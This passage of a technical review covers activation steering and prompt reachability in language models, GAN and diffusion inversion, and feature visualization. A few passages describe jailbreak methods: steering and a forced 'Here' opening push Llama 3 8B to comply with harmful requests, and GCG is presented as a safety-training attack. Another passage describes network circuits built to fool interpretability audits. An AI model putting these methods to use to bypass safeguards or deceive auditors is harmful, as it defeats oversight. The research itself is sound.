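Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2 by using gradient descent to find input vectors that would make the model output chosen text. They succeeded for 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and for 25 strings of random words. The vectors did not have to match the embedding of any token.

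### Steered states and prompts

Mishra and colleagues restrict the inputs to prompts. Their definition of steering adds the same vector v at every token position of one layer. The layers below are unaffected, so for a given text the steered state at position i is rᵢ + v, where v already includes the steering strength. A second prompt s′ reproduces that state at its position k if

rᵢ + v = r′ₖ

They show in three steps that this almost never happens.

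**Random vectors.** For a fixed model and text, the vectors that produce a match are the differences r′ₖ − rᵢ, one for each candidate prompt and position. There are countably many of these, so a vector v drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, equals one of them with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues instead prove this by adding the coordinates of v to the variables in the injectivity argument. The counting argument is enough, and it uses no property of transformers, so the same conclusion would hold for a lookup table that assigned a random vector to every prompt.

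**Difference-of-means vectors.** Once the model is fixed, a real steering vector comes from the model's own states rather than being random, so it might be on the list. If each contrast set contains a single prompt, the vector is certainly on the list, because v = r(s′) − r(s) and adding v to the state of s gives the state of s′, just as full-strength steering on the circle took 0° to 90°. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set.

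With the contrast prompts fixed, v is a weighted sum of real-analytic functions of θ and so is real-analytic itself. The same goes for

g(θ) = |r′ₖ(θ) − rᵢ(θ) − v(θ)|²

As before, the proof needs one θ at which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct it case by case.

Suppose first that the positions i and k differ. Set the weights of the blocks and all token embeddings to zero, so that each state equals its position vector. Choose vectors Pᵢ and Pₖ that point in different directions, and make the rest zero. Then

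v = aPₖ + bPᵢ

where a is the share of positive prompts with length k minus the share of negative prompts with that length, and b is the same difference for length i. If three of ten positive prompts and one of ten negative prompts have length k, for example, a is 0.2. A match requires v = Pₖ − Pᵢ, so a would have to be 1 and b would have to be −1. In other words, every positive prompt would need length k and every negative prompt length i. Mishra and colleagues exclude this by assuming that prompt lengths vary. All three models in their experiments encode position by rotation and have no position vectors to set, so for those models this case needs a different construction.

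If the positions are the same but the tokens there differ, token embeddings replace the position vectors in the argument. A match would then require every positive prompt to end in one of the two tokens and every negative prompt in the other. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues assume that the prompts in a set never all share a token at the same position. Taken literally, this assumption is false for prompts in a chat format, which all open with the same markers, but this case needs only a weaker condition on the final tokens. A contrast set in which all positive examples end in "yes" and all negative ones in "no" would violate even that condition and would need a different choice of θ.

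In the last case, the two prompts have the same token at the same position and differ only in earlier tokens. An attention head then copies the earlier difference forward, as in the injectivity proof. Mishra and colleagues argue that v could cancel this difference only if the contrast sets violated one of the paper's assumptions.

**Vectors chosen to force a match.** Nothing prevents a researcher from setting v = r′ₖ − rᵢ, which produces an exact match at one position. But steering adds the same v at the next position, where a second match would require

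r′ₖ₊₁ − r′ₖ = rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ

For the match to continue, the states of the two prompts would have to change by exactly the same vector from one token to the next. Both sides of this equation are also real-analytic functions, and the equation fails when the position vectors involved are at right angles to one another, so it almost surely fails in general. A researcher could extend the match by computing a new vector for every position, but that would amount to patching in the other prompt's activations.

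### Discrete prompts and continuous embeddings

The function x + sin x is surjective over the real numbers, but not if its inputs are restricted to whole numbers. It is strictly increasing, so it is also injective. The whole-number input 3 gives about 3.141, and "steering" that output by 0.5 gives 3.641. A real input of about 4.638 produces that value, but no whole number does. The nearest outputs from whole numbers are 3.243, from 4, and 4.041, from 5.

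The surjectivity theorem assumes that an input can be any point in embedding space, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens supplies only 128,000 points. In a transformer with pre-layer normalization, some sequence of continuous vectors produces any given steered sequence of states exactly, but almost surely no prompt does. Researchers call a sequence of such freely chosen vectors a soft prompt, and Mishra and colleagues exclude soft prompts from their claim.

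The gap also arises in practice. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recover hidden instructions from training data by first optimizing a soft prompt. Rounding each of its vectors to the nearest token gives a mostly uninterpretable string, so they have the model put the soft prompt into words.

Exact reachability is not a useful test of a direction for either kind of input. Continuous inputs can reach every state, including those made by adding a random vector, while prompts can exactly reach almost none of the states that steering produces, even with the best steering vectors.

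### An activation shifted by a billionth

A state isn't unnatural just because no prompt produces it exactly. If a random vector of length one billionth is added to the activation of an ordinary sentence, then in exact arithmetic almost surely no prompt produces the result, by the same argument as for random vectors. But the later layers are continuous functions, so their output will be almost the same as for the original activation.

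Mishra and colleagues found that the same prompt can produce slightly different activations when it is run in different batches. When recovering prompts from activations, they therefore accepted a token as a match if its distance to the target was about ten times smaller than the next-best token's. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their algorithm still returns the right prompt as long as each state is off by less than half the smallest gap between the states of candidate tokens, so a state that no prompt produces exactly can still identify a single prompt.

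A more useful quantity is the distance from a steered state to the nearest state that a prompt can produce. This distance is at most the length of the added vector, because the original prompt produces a state exactly that far away. It is smaller if another prompt produces a closer state, which would be most interesting if that prompt expresses the concept the vector is supposed to represent. The non-surjectivity theorem gives no lower bound on this distance.

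The paper's main practical conclusion is that success at steering a model into harmful behavior doesn't imply that a prompt could do the same. The conclusion is sound, but the theorem doesn't really support it, because different states can lead to the same text, so a prompt might produce the behavior without reproducing the state. A comparison on harmful requests is better evidence. Forcing the response to begin with "Here" raised Llama 3 8B's compliance rate from 4 to 93 percent, close to the 99 percent that steering achieved. In a version hardened by adversarial training, the forced opening never worked, while steering still succeeded 91 percent of the time. The theorem applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why this simple text-level attack worked on only one.

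Hu and colleagues also found that exact and approximate answers differ. They prove that no prompt fits a data set better than the system prompt that generated it, and that under mild conditions every other prompt fits worse. But in practice, differently worded prompts had most of the same effect.

### Counting states at 16 bits

All three proofs assume real numbers, but an actual model's weights come from a finite set of representable values. That set has measure zero in parameter space, so a guarantee that holds outside a set of measure zero doesn't automatically apply to it. Rounding can also erase the billionth-length shift. Just above 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 or 0.008 apart, depending on the format, so adding something that small to a coordinate of ordinary size changes nothing after rounding. The result is the original activation, which has an exact pre-image.

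Injectivity at a single position fails too, once prompts are long enough. Suppose a state has 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each, which is the width of Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested. It can take at most

2^(2,048 × 16) = 2^32,768

values. With about 128,000 tokens, each token of a prompt contributes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits of choice. Since 32,768 / 16.97 is about 1,931, prompts longer than roughly 1,930 tokens outnumber the possible states. Some of them must share a last-token state exactly.

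This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because in exact arithmetic any finite number of prompts can all have distinct states. It is also consistent with their collision tests, since 100,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of the total. They repeated the tests on models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits and again found no collisions. The count also applies only to a single position. The states at all positions together provide 32,768 bits for every token, far more than the 17 needed to specify it.

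Long prompts do not necessarily reach every steered state, even though prompts of 2,000 tokens outnumber the possible states by a factor of about 2^1,163. The count guarantees only that some states have several prompts, which would be true even if every prompt produced the same state. Whether a given state is reached depends on how the prompts are distributed. If each prompt landed on a state chosen uniformly at random, the chance of missing any particular state would be practically zero. But activations are not spread uniformly, and a steered state might lie in a part of the space that no prompt enters. Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 4-bit weights as at full precision, but they have no theorem for that setting.

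Similar arithmetic applies to closeness. In 2,048 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius of another has 10^−2,048 of its volume, so it would take at least 10^2,048 states to come within a tenth of the larger ball's radius of every point in it. There are about that many 400-token prompts, so the count doesn't rule out fairly short prompts coming close to any steered state. But natural activations concentrate in a small part of the space, and the count doesn't show how near a steered state is to that part.

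## GAN inversion: finding a code is easier than finding a meaningful one

In kernel PCA and language models, the vector is the output of a computation, and researchers look for an input that produces it, whereas in a generative adversarial network (GAN) the vector is the input. Every vector yields some image, but a vector can be unlike the ones the network received in training. Researchers who edited photographs with GANs, mostly between 2016 and 2023, found this to be a major problem. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most of that work, but they have the same problem.

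### From code to image

*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAN as two networks that train against each other. The generator G maps a vector z, called a latent code, to an image G(z). The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. During training, the codes are drawn at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution with variance one in every coordinate.

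Inversion is the search for a code that reproduces a given photograph x:

z* = the z that minimizes the difference between G(z) and x

Almost no photograph has a code that reproduces it exactly. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers and a code typically has 512, so the generator's images occupy zero volume in the space of possible images. An approximate code is usually enough, because the goal is to edit the photograph by moving its code along some direction and generating a new image.

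### Directions among sampled codes

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found such directions with linear classifiers. They generated faces from random codes, scored each face for attributes such as age and smiling, and trained a classifier to predict each attribute from the code. They then used the probe direction for steering, changing a code z to z + αn, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The classifiers were at least 95 percent accurate on faces with clear-cut scores and 75 to 90 percent accurate on all faces. Moving codes along n changed the attributes smoothly, and could put eyeglasses on many faces although the training set had few examples of eyeglasses.

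When an edit moved a code more than about five units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. For a Gaussian code z and any unit vector n, n·z has a standard deviation of one, so fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out. A typical 512-dimensional code has a length of about 22.6, and moving it from the boundary to five units away raises the length only to about 23.2, which is within the normal variation. A code of ordinary length can therefore be in a region that training practically never sampled.

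### StyleGAN's W and W+

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the generator used in most later work on inversion. StyleGAN first maps z, a code in a space called Z, to a second 512-dimensional code w, in a space called W. Codes in Z follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the training images look like. If the training set contains no long-haired men, for example, the map from Z to images has to bend so that no part of Z produces them. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping from Z to W can undo much of the bending, and moving in a straight line through W is more likely to change one attribute at a time.

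At full resolution, StyleGAN normally feeds the same w to 18 layers. The extended space W+ allows a different w for each layer, which gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 free numbers.

A toy generator with two layers shows the effect of this freedom. The first layer outputs its code a, the second multiplies that output by its own code b, and the "image" is the pair of numbers (a, ab). In training both layers receive the same code w, so every image has the form (w, w²) and lies on a parabola. No single code gets closer than 0.70 to the image (1, 3), but separate codes a = 1 and b = 3 produce it exactly. Separate codes also make inverting (0, 0) ambiguous, because a = 0 produces that image whatever b is.

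Real generators also perform worse on combinations of codes that are rare in training. Karras and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. FID rose from 4.4 with one code per image to 17.4 with four codes spread over the layers. In a generator that had received two codes for 90 percent of its training images, FID with four codes was 9.0. All the codes came from W, so only the combinations were unusual.

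### Searching for a code

One way to invert a generator is optimization, which starts with some code, generates its image, and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the image resembles the photograph. Another is to train an encoder, a network that predicts the code from the image in a single pass. Encoders are usually trained on random codes and the images generated from them, so their training data include no real photographs. A hybrid method starts the optimization from the encoder's prediction. But Zhu, Shen and colleagues point out in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) that optimization without a constraint can still move the code far from a good starting point.

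The solution may not be unique. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, notes that inverting even a single ReLU layer can leave uncountably many solutions.

### Cats and cars in a face generator

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, asked which images a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could reproduce. They optimized codes for 25 images, taking 5,000 steps and up to seven minutes for each. Searching in W gave poor results even for faces. Searching in W+ gave good reconstructions of faces and reasonable ones of cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The same search in a generator with random weights did not produce good reconstructions, so the extra numbers in a W+ code do not fully explain the result.

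The codes for these other images were far from those for faces. The average distance from the mean code was 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. Abdal and colleagues then tested whether the codes were meaningful by interpolating between pairs of them. Between two faces, every intermediate image was a convincing face. Between two cars, the intermediate images were not convincing, and between images of different kinds, the outlines of human faces appeared. They suspect that the early layers still produce a face and the later layers cover it. They conclude that any image can have a code in W+ but that only the codes for faces are semantically meaningful.

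Even for faces, a code could reproduce an image accurately without producing a plausible face. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a photograph, the search found a code for a face without a nose, although the generator had learned from complete faces.

### Objects that a generator leaves out

A failed search is hard to interpret, because either the generator cannot produce the image or the search missed the code. Abdal and colleagues saw the second problem when they inverted their own reconstructions, which certainly had codes. The results still lost details, and they lost more with each repetition.

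Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, designed a method to separate the two explanations. They first counted how many pixels each kind of object occupied in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. A generator trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. To see what happened to these objects in individual pictures, they split the generator into early and late layers and searched for an activation r between them from which the late layers would reproduce a photograph.

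This search is easier because r doesn't have to be something the early layers can produce from a code. If no r works, no code works either, because the early layers turn every code into some r. But an r can work even when no code does. In the toy generator, no pair of codes produces (0, 1), so no single code does either, while a pair of codes produces (1, 3) although no single code does.

Bau and colleagues checked the search on generated images, where a solution must exist, and recovered them with a correlation above 99 percent. On photographs, the generator left out large human figures and fences rather than drawing them badly, and drew the scene as if they weren't there. A generator trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed.

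The check makes it unlikely that the search failed but doesn't rule it out, because photographs may be harder to invert than generated images. The search also penalized activations far from those the early layers compute. A person missing from the reconstruction therefore shows only that no activation near the usual ones produces that person; activations farther away might. Abdal and colleagues imposed no such penalty, which may partly explain why their face generator could reproduce a car.

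### Distortion, perceptual quality and editability

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, argue that reconstruction alone is the wrong goal, since at best it returns the photograph one already has. They evaluate an inversion on three properties:

- Distortion is the average difference between the photograph and its reconstruction.
- Perceptual quality is how realistic the reconstruction looks, without comparing it to the photograph.
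- Editability is how well the image keeps its quality when someone moves the code along semantic directions.

"Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation" claims that codes farther from W have lower distortion but worse perceptual quality and editability. A code in W+ can depart from W because its 18 parts differ from one another or because individual parts are unlike anything the mapping from Z produces.

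In their most direct demonstration, they generated a car from a code in W and inverted the image into W+, which gave a second code for nearly the same picture. The same edits worked on the original code but warped the car when applied to the second. This also happens in the toy generator. Adding 1 to both layers' codes moves an image along the parabola if the edit starts from the image's training code. The image (0, 0) has the training code (0, 0), which the edit takes to (1, 1), another point on the parabola. But the code (0, 5) also produces (0, 0), and the edit takes that code to (1, 6), well off the curve.

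So a semantic direction is reliable only near the distribution in which researchers found it, and the starting point may be outside that distribution even if the output looks normal before the edit. The same caution applies to adding a steering vector to an activation that an earlier intervention has moved, even if the model's output still looks normal.

To measure the tradeoff, Tov and colleagues compared their encoder, e4e, with another called pSp. e4e predicts one code plus a small offset for each later layer. Training penalizes large offsets, and a discriminator penalizes codes it can distinguish from real samples of W. When they generated faces from known codes and used each encoder to recover the codes, pSp's average error was 365 units and e4e's was 58. On photographs of faces, pSp had the lower pixel error, 0.03 against 0.05. But when 87 people compared edited faces, they chose the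 e4e version as more realistic 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for unedited reconstructions.

Automatic measures of realism disagreed about the edited faces, with pSp scoring better on FID and e4e scoring better on another statistical measure. Tov and colleagues distrust both measures, because an inversion that gave every man a realistic beard would score badly even though each picture looked real. The human raters judged only realism, not whether the edit had changed the intended attribute, so an edit that did nothing could have scored well.

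A further test, latent editing consistency, catches edits that leave the image unchanged. It inverts a photograph, edits the code, generates the edited image, inverts that image, undoes the edit and measures the distance from the first code. If the image didn't change, undoing the edit moves the code away from where it started. The average distance for faces was 55 with pSp and 22 with e4e. Part of the drop may be only because e4e's codes are less spread out, since the test doesn't correct for scale.

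### Keeping codes near the trained distribution

The in-domain inversion method of Zhu and colleagues, known as IDInvert, trains its encoder on real photographs. The encoder's code has to reproduce the photograph through the fixed generator, and a discriminator judges whether the result looks real. An optimization then refines the code z while adding a penalty proportional to

|z − E(G(z))|

where E is the encoder. The penalty is large when the encoder would assign a different code to the image that z generates. In the toy generator, an encoder that returned (0, 0) for the image (0, 0) would penalize the alternative code (0, 5) by five units.

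On faces, IDInvert's pixel error was twice that of Image2StyleGAN, 0.053 against 0.026. But its images were more realistic, with an FID of 17 against 32 for edits and 47 against 78 for interpolations. Zhu and colleagues also used the boundaries for age, gender, eyeglasses and pose to classify the inverted codes, and the results were more accurate for IDInvert's codes. So when codes leave the trained distribution, a direction can become worse at detecting an attribute as well as editing it.

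Reconstruction became almost perfect when the encoder could also set the generator's noise inputs, which normally add random detail such as the placement of hairs. The encoder then had 181,920 numbers to describe an image made of 196,608. The pixel error fell from 0.068 to 0.0004, but the FID of interpolated images worsened from 42 to 58. Good reconstruction doesn't show that a code is meaningful, and with enough free numbers it hardly depends on what the generator has learned. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, because their training also rewards accurate reconstruction.

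A poor reconstruction can be more informative than a good one. Zhu and colleagues used two methods to invert a photograph of a bedroom through a face generator. Image2StyleGAN recovered the bedroom, whereas IDInvert's result still had the outline of a face, as expected from a network trained only on faces.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *LSAP*, replace the discriminator on codes with a simple distance. StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator, cancels the length of the vector that controls each layer, so codes that are far apart can generate identical images. Cao and colleagues therefore scale these vectors to length one and measure the angle between them and the average for random codes. Adding this measure to the training objective gave the following results on faces, where lower is better in every column:

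| Encoder | Pixel error | Distance from the average code | Editing consistency (smile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pSp | 0.035 | 0.10 | 55.9 |
| e4e | 0.048 | 0.04 | 22.3 |
| LSAP | 0.040 | 0.03 | 14.0 |

LSAP improved on e4e in every column, so e4e had not reached the limit of the tradeoff. But closeness to the average is only a proxy for belonging to the distribution. For example, an encoder that returned the average code for every photograph would be useless despite its excellent distance score.

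Other methods change the generator instead of the code. *Robust GAN inversion* (Sevriugov and Oseledets, 2023) keeps the code in W and adjusts some of the generator's weights until it reproduces the photograph. Its pixel error on faces was 0.007, compared with 0.062 for e4e. Constraining the weights too little, however, reduced image quality and made edits less effective. Cao and colleagues found that such refinements keep the faults of the initial code. When aging a face with e4e also added glasses, the refined versions had glasses too.

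### Inversion in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it in many steps. To edit a photograph, researchers look for starting noise that would produce it, often by running the steps backwards (DDIM inversion). Each backward step is approximate, and *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) warns that the resulting errors can carry over into the edit.

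According to *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025), methods that solve each backward step more exactly reconstruct the photograph better but still leave it hard to edit. *SSI-DM* (2026) attributes much of this difficulty to the recovered noise, which isn't Gaussian and retains structure from the image. It adds a little random noise to the photograph before inverting it, which brings the recovered noise closer to the noise the model received in training.

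*ResetEdit* (2026) avoids the approximation by making the original starting noise recoverable from the generated image. This works only for images the model produced, because a photograph has no original noise to recover.

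## Feature visualization: generating an input that excites a direction

GAN inversion searches for a vector that reproduces a whole image. Researchers who study image classifiers usually have a weaker goal, which is to generate an image whose activation projects strongly on a chosen direction in the network's activation space. This technique is called activation maximization, and the resulting images are called feature visualizations. It nearly always succeeds, but the image may be unlike anything the network normally processes.

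### Maximizing a projection

Let h(x) be the activation that an image x produces at some layer, and let v be a direction. Activation maximization looks for

x* = the x that maximizes v·h(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and the number λ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, it computes how the total would change with every pixel and shifts the pixels slightly so that the total rises. Most published visualizations are of units, meaning single neurons or channels, but the method works for any other direction too.

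Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, treat this and the full inversion of an activation as two versions of one problem. Both minimize a loss plus a penalty, and only the loss differs. For a target vector t, the losses are, up to scaling,

inversion: |h(x) − t|²

activation maximization: −h(x)·t

Under a Gaussian kernel, all mapped inputs have the same length, so the two losses favor the same input. In a neural network, the lengths vary. Suppose the target is (1, 0), one image produces the activation (1, 0), and another produces (5, 5). Inversion favors the first image, which matches the target exactly. Activation maximization favors the second, because its activation has a dot product of 5 with the target rather than 1, even though it points 45° away.

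Inversion helps researchers find out what information a layer keeps. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered an image's colors and rough contours even from a classifier's final class probabilities. The target in such studies comes from a real image, so an exact pre-image exists. Activation maximization needs no such target, so researchers can apply it to a direction that no image produced.

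### What the penalty supplies

Without a penalty, the search returns an image full of fine-grained noise that still excites the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) relates this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to make a classifier mislabel them. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in real images tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

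There are several ways to suppress it. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels removes noise but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step favors patterns that still excite the unit after they move. The strongest remedy is a learned prior. For example, the search can adjust a GAN's codes instead of pixels, so that every candidate resembles a photograph. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the prior. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that methods with a learned prior inevitably score better on FID, so realism is as poor a guide here as it was with learned decoders. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls the penalty a pre-interpretation because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images, whether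 or not the state has an equivalent among them.

Nobody has a general measure of how much of a visualization comes from the penalty, but comparisons between methods suggest that much of it does. *VITAL* (2025) produced fairly clean pictures of object classes where most earlier methods produced highly repetitive patterns on the same networks, so the difference in appearance must come from the methods.

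A single visualization can mislead even when it is clear. One unit's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, optimizing them to differ from one another as well as to excite the unit. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit confirmed this, because they included a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

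### Coherent examples for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random directions are as interpretable as units, although they judged this by eye. Instead of generating images, they searched images held out of training for those that projected most strongly on a unit's axis and those that projected most strongly on a random direction. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the upper right. AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, gave similar results.

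Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had labeled the pixels belonging to various objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each unit, they marked the image locations where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

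They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, taken over the whole data set, exceeded 0.04. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer and scored the rotated coordinates the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other collections of photographs, and interpretability again fell significantly.

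The rotation destroys no information, since the later layers could undo it. The drop probably occurs because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the axes a special role during training. This explanation doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images with the highest activations, while Bau and colleagues required a match over every location in the top 0.5 percent of activations. A fifth of the concepts still had a detector under that stricter test. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

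*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of the language model BERT, helps to explain why extreme examples look coherent in almost any direction. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences without being told whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the random draws. But the patterns changed with the source of the text. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

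BERT gives similar sentences nearby activations, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to be close to one another and have something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster farthest along the direction differs between data sets. We should therefore expect coherent top examples even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. They can suggest a hypothesis, and incoherent examples would count against the idea that the direction represents a single concept. But showing that it does requires a pattern that holds across data sets and at moderate activations. The pattern should also be clearer than those for random directions, and this comparison matters just as much for dictionary features.

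### Circuits that fool a visualization

A generated image may have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by building such units. In InceptionV1, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They also trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Three further units then compute, in effect,

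B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization is a donut.

Replacing D with a hand-made filter turned the visualization into the Mona Lisa. Geirhos and colleagues also added such a circuit to every unit of the last layer, so that each unit's visualization belonged to another class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because E misclassified a few photographs.

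Their second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that feature visualizations usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they added a term to each unit of one layer. The term includes a constant negative enough to keep it at zero for natural images. During visualization, the activation grows large enough to switch the term on, and the term then determines the picture. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy did not change.

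Both methods require altering the network, which a company hiding something from an auditor could do. They don't show that ordinary training produces units like these.

### Processing paths in an unaltered network

To look for a similar mismatch in a normal InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues used the units of its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it ought to excite roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. At each layer they measured the rank correlation between the two sets of activations and rescaled it:

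score = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the similarity between photographs of a class and the visualization of that class, s₁ is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s₀ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for a cat visualization as to those for photographs of pizza or airplanes. It rose only in the last third.

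Some of this gap may be harmless. A visualization is supposed to isolate what excites a unit, so it lacks the backgrounds and lighting that photographs share, and these affect many units in the early layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ. But the mismatch extends into layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should resemble a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested one visualization method on one network, and they regard passing the check as necessary, but not sufficient, for a visualization to be trustworthy.

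### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualization would let us predict a unit's activation on a new input. They assume we know the inputs that excite the unit most and least, and its activation on both. Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general, and even for trained ones, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. No rule can even reliably tell whether the new input's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

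The problem already arises for linear functions of two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are lit and their minimum of 0 when both are dark, so their visualizations are identical. But when only the first pixel is lit, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so the visualizations don't show which pixel matters more to each function.

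These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds for every unit. They don't imply that visualizations are usually misleading, and they don't apply when a researcher also looks at how the unit responds to ordinary images.

### Do visualizations help people predict a unit?

Defenders of the method have always recommended such checks, as in the spoon example. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualizations alongside natural examples to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. Experiments with people give some idea of how much the generated images contribute.

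Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. People were right 82 percent of the time when the references were generated images and 92 percent when they were photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only one reference image, the figures were 65 and 73 percent. So generated images contain information about how units respond to photographs, however the network processes them. The reference photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs.

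A second study by the same group, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim that visualizations isolate what excites a unit, such as a dog's eye rather than the whole face. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. Their accuracy was 68 percent with generated reference images, 60 percent with no references, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and generated images. Visualizations helped compared with no references, but adding them to photographs brought no measurable gain. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that units in bigger networks, or in networks trained on more data,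 were no easier for people to interpret.

### Searching for prompts

Unlike pixels, the tokens of a prompt can't change by small amounts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method developed to attack safety training, gets around this by using gradients to estimate the effect of every possible token replacement. It then tries some of the promising replacements and keeps the best. The resulting prompts are usually gibberish.

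Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the prompt t that maximizes

f(t) − λ × (average of −log p over the tokens of t)

where f(t) is the activation of interest and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones. The average, called cross-entropy, is low for predictable text. Since the best λ differs from one direction to another, EPO maintains eight prompts with different values. In each of 300 rounds, it creates 32 variants of every prompt by replacing one token, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. The outcome is a series of prompts that runs from fluent text with a weak activation to garbled text with a strong one.

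Thompson and colleagues examined a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". Using EPO, they also found that it responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie example, if", which rarely appear in ordinary text. Many unrelated prompts also excited the neuron at levels below about half its maximum activation, so looking only at the strongest prompts would have missed them.

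They also ran EPO on 50 random directions at each of seven layers of the residual stream. It found prompts that projected onto these directions more strongly than anything in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they kept only reasonably fluent prompts, the projections were about as strong as those from ordinary text, or slightly weaker. So finding a fluent prompt that strongly excites a direction isn't, by itself, evidence that the direction is meaningful.

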